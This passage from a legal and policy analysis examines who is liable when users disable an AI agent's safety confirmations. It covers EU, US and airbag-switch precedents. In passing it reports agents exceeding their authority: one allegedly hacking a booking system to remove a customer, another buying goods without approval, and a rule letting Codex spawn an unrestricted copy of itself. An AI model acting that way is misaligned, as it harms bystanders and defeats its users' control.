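Article 15 bars contracts from excluding or limiting a vendor's liability to the injured person, and bars national laws from capping it. A clause like Cursor's, under which the user assumes all the risks of automatic execution, could not defeat a consumer's claim under the directive.

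A vendor can't treat the user's click on an acceptance dialog as a waiver, but it can offer the click as evidence that the user understood the danger and was careless to go ahead. The user's own fault can reduce the award.

Article 15 also protects only claims that the directive covers. If an agent deletes both a family's pictures and a company's accounts, the vendor's liability cap does not limit the family's claim but may still limit the company's.

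### Ana's photographs, then Marko's

Ana lives in Croatia, one of the countries that have enacted the directive. In 2027 she installs a newly released agent on her home computer, turns off its safety confirmations and asks it to delete duplicate photographs. It also deletes the originals, including the only pictures of her children's early years. A recovery firm charges €3,000 to restore them.

The vendor would argue that nobody expects an agent to ask for approval after its user has told it not to. Ana can convincingly reply that her complaint is that the agent deleted originals when she had asked it to remove duplicates, not that it failed to ask. People may reasonably expect a tool to stay within its task even with its confirmations off.

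Suppose the court agrees that the agent was defective but finds Ana 60% at fault because she carelessly let it work unattended on her only copies. Under Article 13, her fault can reduce or eliminate the vendor's liability. The article provides no formula, so national law decides by how much. If the court reduces the award by 60%, the vendor owes her €1,200.

A week later the agent follows a link to a storage drive that Ana shares with her neighbour, Marko. It deletes his family photographs as well, and restoring them also costs €3,000. Marko never used the agent or saw its settings. Ana is again 60% to blame, but this time the vendor owes the whole €3,000. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, and Ana is a third party to Marko's claim.

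| Whose photographs | Circumstances | Vendor owes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | She turned off confirmations and is 60% at fault | €1,200, or nothing if the court removes the claim entirely |
| Marko's | Ana is 60% at fault and Marko is blameless | €3,000 |
| Marko's | He can download free copies | €0 |
| Marko's | They were for his photography business | €0 |

The vendor can try to recover €1,800 from Ana if Croatian law gives it a right of contribution. Its terms might also require her to reimburse it for other people's claims. Article 15 would not clearly forbid such a clause, because Ana is not the injured person in Marko's case, but EU rules on unfair consumer terms might. Marko could instead sue Ana directly, but he would have to prove she was careless, and he could not collect the same loss twice.

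His own conduct, or that of anyone he is responsible for, could still reduce his award. If he had put his teenage son in charge of the drive and the son had turned off the confirmations, the vendor might be able to use the son's carelessness to reduce the award.

This helps Marko only if the agent was defective. Article 13 prevents the vendor from reducing its liability for a defect by blaming Ana, but it does not make the vendor responsible for everything Ana does with a product that isn't defective. A vendor sued by a bystander will therefore focus mostly on defending the design.

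The €3,000 is also far from the pictures' real value. If nobody could restore them, Ana and Marko might have almost no financial loss to claim. The directive covers non-material losses only to the extent that national law does. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* lists related non-material losses among those covered by Croatia's amendments, but a court there might not extend this to grief over lost photographs. The vendor could then owe less if its agent destroyed files permanently than if they could be restored for a fee.

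Vendors may object that Article 13 makes them pay for their users' carelessness, since a claim against someone like Ana is often worth little. Users may also take less care with other people's files. But Marko could not protect himself against a setting he did not know about, while the vendor decided whether to offer the switch and can spread the cost across its customers. The rule gives vendors a reason to make an off switch safer for outsiders, for example by keeping confirmations for shared drives.

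The effect would be much larger in cases of serious injury. If Article 13 had governed the Key Largo crash, a finding that Autopilot was defective would have made Tesla liable to the victims for the full $129 million in compensation, not 33% of it. Under the same rule, if Vanderbilt's medicine cabinet had been defective, neither the nurse's mistake nor the hospital's settings would have reduced the maker's liability to the patient's family.

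### Human oversight and secure defaults

A product can also be defective because it lacks the safety that another law requires. Two EU laws are relevant to disabled safeguards, although their main product requirements do not apply yet.

The first is the AI Act, whose Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants, assess credit or control critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This tendency is similar to approval fatigue.

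Article 14 does not require someone to approve every action. A system with no confirmation prompts could comply if a trained operator can follow its work and stop it in time. It would be much harder to justify a switch that lets a system make irreversible changes faster than anyone could react.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A company that turned off a high-risk system's confirmations against the instructions would probably violate the article.

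A product's breach of Article 14 could trigger the directive's presumption that the product is defective, if the article was meant to prevent the damage in question. A deployer's breach of Article 26 does not make the product defective, but it is evidence against the deployer in an ordinary fault claim. Because the deployer is a third party, its breach does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim.

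Claimants will have to wait for the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. EU governments gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

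Even then, Article 14 would probably not help Ana, because a home agent that tidies photographs is not normally classed as high-risk, and the article is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not photo collections.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, because it applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply these products with secure default settings and a way to restore them, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. They will also have to tell users how changes to the product can affect the security of their data. This information resembles the "loosening guides" that the American agency CISA recommends.

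The Act governs the state in which a product is delivered, so it does not forbid settings that let users turn off safety confirmations. Someone who changes a secure default can't complain that the default was insecure, though they can complain that the vendor did not explain the consequences. The Act would matter more in a case like Snowflake's, where customers who kept the default settings were exposed.

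It is less certain that an unwanted deletion is a cybersecurity failure. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into deleting files, the connection to cybersecurity is clear. If the agent misunderstood Ana, she would have to rely on the Act's requirement to protect stored data against changes that the user did not authorise, and the vendor would answer that her settings authorised the deletion.

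### Which countries have enacted it

At least five member states have passed laws to carry out the directive. According to Reed Smith, Hungary's parliament was first, in December 2025, and Lithuania's followed on 25 June 2026. Wolf Theiss reports that Croatia's parliament voted on 19 June 2026 and that Slovakia has also enacted its law. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October.

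Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had not finished transposing the directive into national law by late November, according to Wolf Theiss. Austria's justice ministry published its draft only on 23 October, and as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In August, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and only initial steps in France and Ireland.

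If a country is late to enact the directive, its consumers generally cannot rely on the directive to sue a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can, but they may not be able to read data loss into an old statute that doesn't mention it. The victim might then have a claim against the state for its delay. Bulgaria's draft law would avoid part of this problem by applying to products sold after 8 December even if parliament adopts it later.

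### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive applies mainly to manufacturers and others who supply products. It hardly covers Ana, or a deployer whose staff turn off confirmations on a customer's system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault.

That proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. For people using AI privately, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when required and able to do so. Marko could have argued that turning off confirmations was such interference, but Ana would have replied that she had only used a setting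 the vendor supplied.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Fault claims over AI therefore depend on each country's rules about carelessness, causation and evidence, and the differences can determine whether a victim recovers anything. French law compensates financial harm caused by carelessness fairly broadly, whereas German law usually does so only if the defendant also damaged something like health or property. The dental clinics might therefore have a reasonable claim against a careless supplier's vendor in Paris but a poor one in Berlin.

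Politicians disagree about whether to revive the proposal. In an October debate, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

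The AI Act can make dangerous conduct less likely, but it gives victims no general right to compensation, and its fines do not go to them. The product liability directive now gives consumers such a right against vendors. It does not help businesses that lose data, or anyone whose best claim is against the person or company that turned the confirmations off.

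## American rules: airbag switches, California's AB 316 and AI liability bills

The United States has no general law like the EU's product liability directive, and no federal rule governs when people may turn off an AI product's safety confirmations. But federal regulators have had detailed rules for car airbag off switches since the 1990s, and they studied how people used the switches.

### Who may disable a car's safety equipment

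A section of the U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling safety equipment that federal standards require. In a 2002 letter to a company that adapted vehicles, NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, explained that the ban applies even when the owner asks for the change. The penalty at the time was $5,000 per violation.

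The ban does not stop owners from modifying their own cars, although state law may. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) adds that the ban does not cover a friend who does the work for free, and that a company with its own repair shop can disable the airbags in its fleet. Congress mainly wanted safety equipment to last for the life of the car, so that later buyers would have it too.

If the same rule applied to coding agents, a developer could still rewrite a program to remove its confirmations, but a vendor could not supply a bypass mode without the regulator's permission. Current practice is nearly the opposite, since vendors supply the bypass mode and sometimes forbid users to tamper with the program.

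### Permission to turn off an airbag

Early airbags needed an exception to the ban. By 1 November 1997 they had saved about 2,620 people but had also killed 87 in low-speed crashes. The victims were too close to the airbag when it inflated, and most were not wearing a seat belt properly. Most people could avoid the danger by wearing a belt, moving the seat back and putting children in the rear, but a few could not, such as very short drivers and parents whose vehicles had no back seat.

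In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting any owner have an airbag permanently deactivated after reading a brochure and signing a form. The stricter final rule, issued that November, let dealers and repair shops install only a switch, and only after NHTSA approved each request. The agency preferred switches because deactivation is "off for one, off for all", whereas a driver with a switch can turn the airbag back on for the next passenger.

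Owners qualified for a switch on the driver's airbag if a driver could not sit at least 10 inches from it, or had a medical condition that made the airbag more dangerous than a crash without one. They qualified for a passenger switch if a passenger had such a condition, or if an infant or a child aged 12 or under had to ride in front.

NHTSA's two-page *Request for Air Bag On-Off Switch* required owners to tick the reason that applied and certify that they had read the brochure. They also had to acknowledge that without the airbag, even a belted person might hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windshield. A false statement could lead to prosecution. The switch had to work with a key and have a light that showed when the airbag was off. The installer gave the owner an insert for the car's manual and had seven days to report the work to NHTSA.

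This process was much better evidence of an informed choice than a click on an acceptance dialog, because the owner had to give a reason and read about safer alternatives. The light also alerted people who had never seen the form. A similar notice in an agent would not reach a bystander whose files are on a shared drive.

Dealers worried that injured people would sue them for installing the switches. NHTSA considered adding a standard liability waiver to the form but dropped the idea, partly because a waiver signed by the owner would not bind family members, friends or later owners. It left dealers to write their own waivers. It also argued that dealers had little reason to worry, since an occupant of the car would always make the final decision about whether the airbag was on. That argument is reasonable when a driver turns off their own airbag but weak when the injured person is a child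 in the passenger seat.

### What drivers did with the switches

Morgan (2003), in *Results of the Survey on the Use of Passenger Air Bag On-Off Switches*, a report for NHTSA, found that the agency had authorised 91,482 switches by August 2002. Only 12,513 of them, about 14%, were known to have been installed. Some installers may not have reported their work, and some owners may have decided against a switch because of the price.

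Better information also seems to have reduced demand for switches. In an August 1997 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 27% of respondents said they wanted a switch for the driver's airbag. The figure fell to 12% after interviewers explained the cost, the benefits of airbags and other ways to reduce the risk.

Far more people got a switch without asking for one, because NHTSA had since 1995 let manufacturers fit passenger airbag switches in vehicles with no room for a baby seat in the back. By July 2001, 11.7 million pickup trucks on the road had one. Their buyers did not have to give a reason or read a brochure.

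In 2000 Morgan's surveyors interviewed 3,182 pickup drivers in four states while their passengers were still in the truck. Almost all (97%) knew whether the passenger airbag was on. But it was wrongly on in 48% of the trucks whose only front passengers were children aged 1 to 12, and wrongly off in 17% of the trucks carrying only passengers aged 13 or older. Morgan estimated that 17 adults had died by the end of 2001 because someone had switched off their airbag. The sample was not national, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

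Drivers who had the switch in the wrong position therefore usually knew how it was set. Many misjudged which children were at risk. Some left the airbag off all the time because they feared forgetting to turn it off for a child, and some who had borrowed a truck did not want to change the owner's setting. Agent users could easily make similar mistakes, such as turning off confirmations for a disposable project and leaving them off when they start work on a live system. A status light does little for someone who knows the setting but misjudges the danger. Turning confirmations back on automatically after each project would at least deal with forgetting.

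Morgan thought switches could only be temporary, because they rely on people to set them correctly. Advanced airbags, which sense who is in the seat and adjust how they deploy or don't deploy at all, have since largely replaced them. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2024), NHTSA reported no confirmed airbag deaths among children in vehicles with certified advanced airbags, though parents had also become more likely to put children in the back seat. Requests for switches averaged only 58 a year from 2015 to 2017. NHTSA proposed to keep switches available indefinitely, but for fewer people.

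In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule* (1997), Joan Claybrook, then president of the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the rule but blamed airbag deaths on manufacturers that had installed airbags with serious design flaws. Her criticism also applies to AI vendors whose confirmation prompts are so frequent that people turn them off.

Automatic review is coding agents' closest equivalent to an advanced airbag, but it misses some dangerous commands, so a regulator would have less reason to rely on it alone.

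### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law does not address product settings. The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, and it became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

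The rule therefore covers users and deployers as well as vendors. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. If that customer sued in California, neither the user nor the vendor could argue in defense that the agent had acted on its own. The customer would still have to prove that one of them was careless or committed some other legal wrong.

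AB 316 probably changes the outcome of few cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the argument that the bill bars, and cited the Canadian tribunal that had rejected it in the airline chatbot case. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because they feared courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants keep their other defences.

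Those other defences matter most when a user has turned off confirmations. A vendor can still argue that the missing prompt did not cause the loss or that the harm was unforeseeable, and can present evidence of the user's comparative fault. But the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity", so a jury presumably cannot assign 30% of the blame to the AI agent and reduce the victim's award by that share.

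The difference between a forbidden argument and a permitted one may be small. A vendor cannot argue that its agent decided by itself to use a password from an unrelated file, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do that. The permitted argument is about what the vendor could have known, so the plaintiff can answer it with evidence such as earlier incident reports or published tests of agents exceeding their instructions. Judges will have to make sure that vendors who make this argument address that evidence.

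AB 316 also leaves the economic loss rule and contractual liability caps in place. For a company that has lost only data, these are usually bigger obstacles than the defence the law removed.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers, covering careless design and inadequate warnings.

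A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use, and this caused the harm. A deployer that picked a setting from the vendor's menu could argue that it had done neither. The vendor's strongest reply would be to cite its own documentation. If the manual recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers, a company that knowingly ran it on live systems arguably used the product contrary to its intended use. Under the bill, vendors would therefore benefit from writing specific limits into their instructions, though a court might ask why a vendor that knew the limits did not enforce them.

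The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive people's rights under it or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. This could make unenforceable the clauses in some coding agents' terms that require users to assume every risk of automatic execution.

The AI LEAD Act had not become law by August 2026. That month, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specific to AI. If Congress does not pass the AI LEAD Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

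### A model bill for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft bill that has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The bill would make the most capable AI models products under state law and their developers the manufacturers. Like AB 316, it would rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously.

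Under the draft, a developer could avoid liability as a manufacturer only by proving that someone else had changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change had caused the harm. Ordinary configuration and use within the limits described in the developer's documentation do not count as substantial modifications, so a user who turns on a documented bypass mode has not made one.

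The developer would also be responsible for foreseeable misuse. In deciding whether a model is defective, courts would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention. A New York court applying that test could no longer end its analysis, as *Robinson* did, on finding that the safeguard was sound until someone defeated it.

The draft also addresses safety confirmations. For a model that works interactively under a person's direction, courts would consider whether it supported approval of each action. For one that works autonomously, they would look for limits on where it may operate, continuing monitoring and a way to stop it. If a user turned off the prompts, a court would therefore ask what other controls were left. A control that is impractical in real conditions would not shield a developer from liability, so plaintiffs would have a good argument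 that approval fatigue makes prompts impractical.

Developers would have to keep records, including incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour, for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

In the earlier example of the flooded warehouse, the shop downstairs lost stock worth $1,000,000, and the jury put 60% of the blame on the user and 40% on the vendor. Under the draft, if the vendor also developed the model and a court found the model defective, the shop could collect the full $1,000,000 from the vendor, because everyone in the supply chain who helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable. The vendor could then seek a $600,000 contribution from the user, but it could not rely on a contract requiring the user to cover the vendor's liability. The draft voids such clauses, as well as terms of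 service that waive or limit claims under the act.

These rules would protect bystanders well, but they might treat some users harshly. The draft defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. A hobbyist who turned off confirmations and flooded a neighbour's property could therefore owe the neighbour for the entire loss, even if most of the fault was the vendor's.

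Another weakness is that the draft treats the model as the product, while confirmations are usually part of the program that runs the model. When Cursor runs one of Anthropic's models, Cursor designs the approval settings, but Anthropic would be the manufacturer. Courts could correct for this when dividing the loss among defendants, since they would have to consider whose decisions contributed to the defect. But that would not help Anthropic if Cursor could not pay its share.

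The draft does not expressly abolish the economic loss rule either. It applies the state's existing product liability law to AI models, so a business's claim might still fail if it lost only data.

### Undoing a mistaken order

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, already gives a missing confirmation a legal consequence. Section 10 covers mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary automated checkout.

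Suppose Lena wants 10 lamps but types 100, and the shop's system accepts the order without a review page or a way to cancel. She can undo the order if she promptly tells the shop that she made a mistake and did not mean to be bound, takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, and has not used or benefited from them. She would not have this right if the system had shown her the order and asked her to confirm it. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

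The section does not specifically cover off switches. If Lena had turned off order confirmations in her account, the shop could argue that she had declined a chance to catch mistakes. She could reply that the system gave her no chance to correct this particular order. The shop could avoid the argument by giving customers an hour to cancel, which would let them correct errors without interrupting them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way.

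Section 10 fits less well when the customer's own AI agent makes the mistake. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts that OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, but the safeguard failed. Fowler had not mistyped anything, and the agent that made the mistake was acting for him, not for the shop. He would have had a better argument under agency law, or against OpenAI. The section also only cancels transactions, so it does not compensate anyone for deleted files.

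### Safeguards that nobody can turn off

A regulator could require vendors to keep certain confirmations on permanently. The best reason is that bystanders have no say in the settings, and the pickup survey shows how often people set a safety switch wrongly even when they know its position. With a permanent safeguard, courts also wouldn't have to decide what a user understood months before an accident.

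The airbag deaths are the best argument against forbidding users to switch off a safeguard. A safeguard that helps most people can hurt a few, and its designers may not know which people are at risk until someone dies. NHTSA also expected that if it refused to allow switches, more people would have their airbags disabled illegally or try to do it themselves, with no warning light or record for the next driver. Software users can get around a safeguard even more easily. For example, some OpenAI staff wrote a rule to let Codex start an unrestricted copy of itself.

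A permanent safeguard is easiest to defend when it is narrow. Delaying the permanent deletion of a live database by 48 hours would barely inconvenience most customers, but requiring a person to approve every terminal command would stop agents from working overnight.

### Off switches by permission

Requiring permission reserves the switch for people who need it, makes them explain why, and discourages casual use. The fall in demand from 27% to 12% after a short explanation suggests that many people who want a switch would change their minds if they learned about safer alternatives, although people's survey answers may differ from what they would buy.

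Scale is the main problem. NHTSA received about 400 deactivation requests a week at the peak in 1997, while a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode, too many for any agency to review one at a time. NHTSA could also define the people at risk fairly precisely, with a 10-inch distance and an age limit. Nobody has an equally simple test for which agents are safe to run without confirmations, and the answer can change when an agent gets access to another system.

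NHTSA considered requiring documents as proof but relied on signed statements because it decided that documents would be too burdensome. A short driver, for example, might have had to send in a photograph with a ruler. A similar scheme for AI agents could let each company's administrator approve requests and require a stated reason, an expiry date and a list of the systems the agent can reach. But the administrator works for the company, which benefits from faster work, so this would protect outsiders less than review by a regulator.

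### Mandatory logs and warnings

Rules about logs and warnings let users keep their choice of settings and cost vendors comparatively little. They also help establish what happened, which is the hardest part of many of these cases. A log could show that an update had changed the user's setting, or that the user had approved the command. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining an AI system's inner workings, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Fault is often harder to infer from a deleted folder, so a log of the request and the settings would be particularly useful.

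The main objection is that neither measure prevents an accident by itself. Many pickup drivers exposed children to the airbag even though they had a warning light and knew whether the airbag was on. Logs can also contain confidential code or personal messages, and keeping them for six years gives thieves more data to steal. A rule could reduce that danger by requiring vendors to record the settings, the command and who approved it, but not the whole conversation.

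### Immunity in exchange for audits

Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this option the "carrot". A company would accept outside audits and disclose more about its safety practices, and in return the law would shield it from some claims. This is attractive because an auditor can find a bad design before it hurts anyone, while a lawsuit comes afterwards. Companies might also discuss failures more openly if they did not expect each disclosure to become evidence against them.

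SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a milder version. If a private body designated by the state's attorney general certified an AI system, courts would presume that its maker was not liable, but an injured person could overcome the presumption with evidence. Florida's failed driver-assistance bill would also have limited some companies' liability.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 made the standard argument against immunity, which is that a company that cannot be sued has less reason to be careful and injured people must bear losses they did not cause. Off switches make the problem worse, because an auditor who tests an agent with its confirmations on learns little about how it behaves without them. An audit would have to cover every mode the vendor offers, under the conditions in which customers use it. Even then, immunity would leave an injured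 bystander to sue a user who might have no money.

### No-fault compensation

Haykel's third option, the "net", would pay victims from a fund without deciding who was to blame. It would suit victims like the dental clinics, which suffered real losses but would probably fail in a claim against the vendor, and those whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Victims would not have to prove that a design was defective or that one more prompt would have changed the user's mind.

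Workers' compensation already pays injured employees in this way, but employees in the New York machine cases still sued the manufacturers. A fund for AI losses would need a rule about whether victims could still sue after taking its money.

The fund could also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If every vendor contributed the same amount, a vendor that kept a dangerous switch would pay no more than one that had replaced it. Contributions could rise with the claims each product generates, as insurance premiums do, but the fund would then have to decide how much of each loss to attribute to the model, the program around it and the customer who turned off the confirmations. That would bring back some of the disputes about blame that the fund was meant to avoid, though victims would be paid before those disputes were settled.
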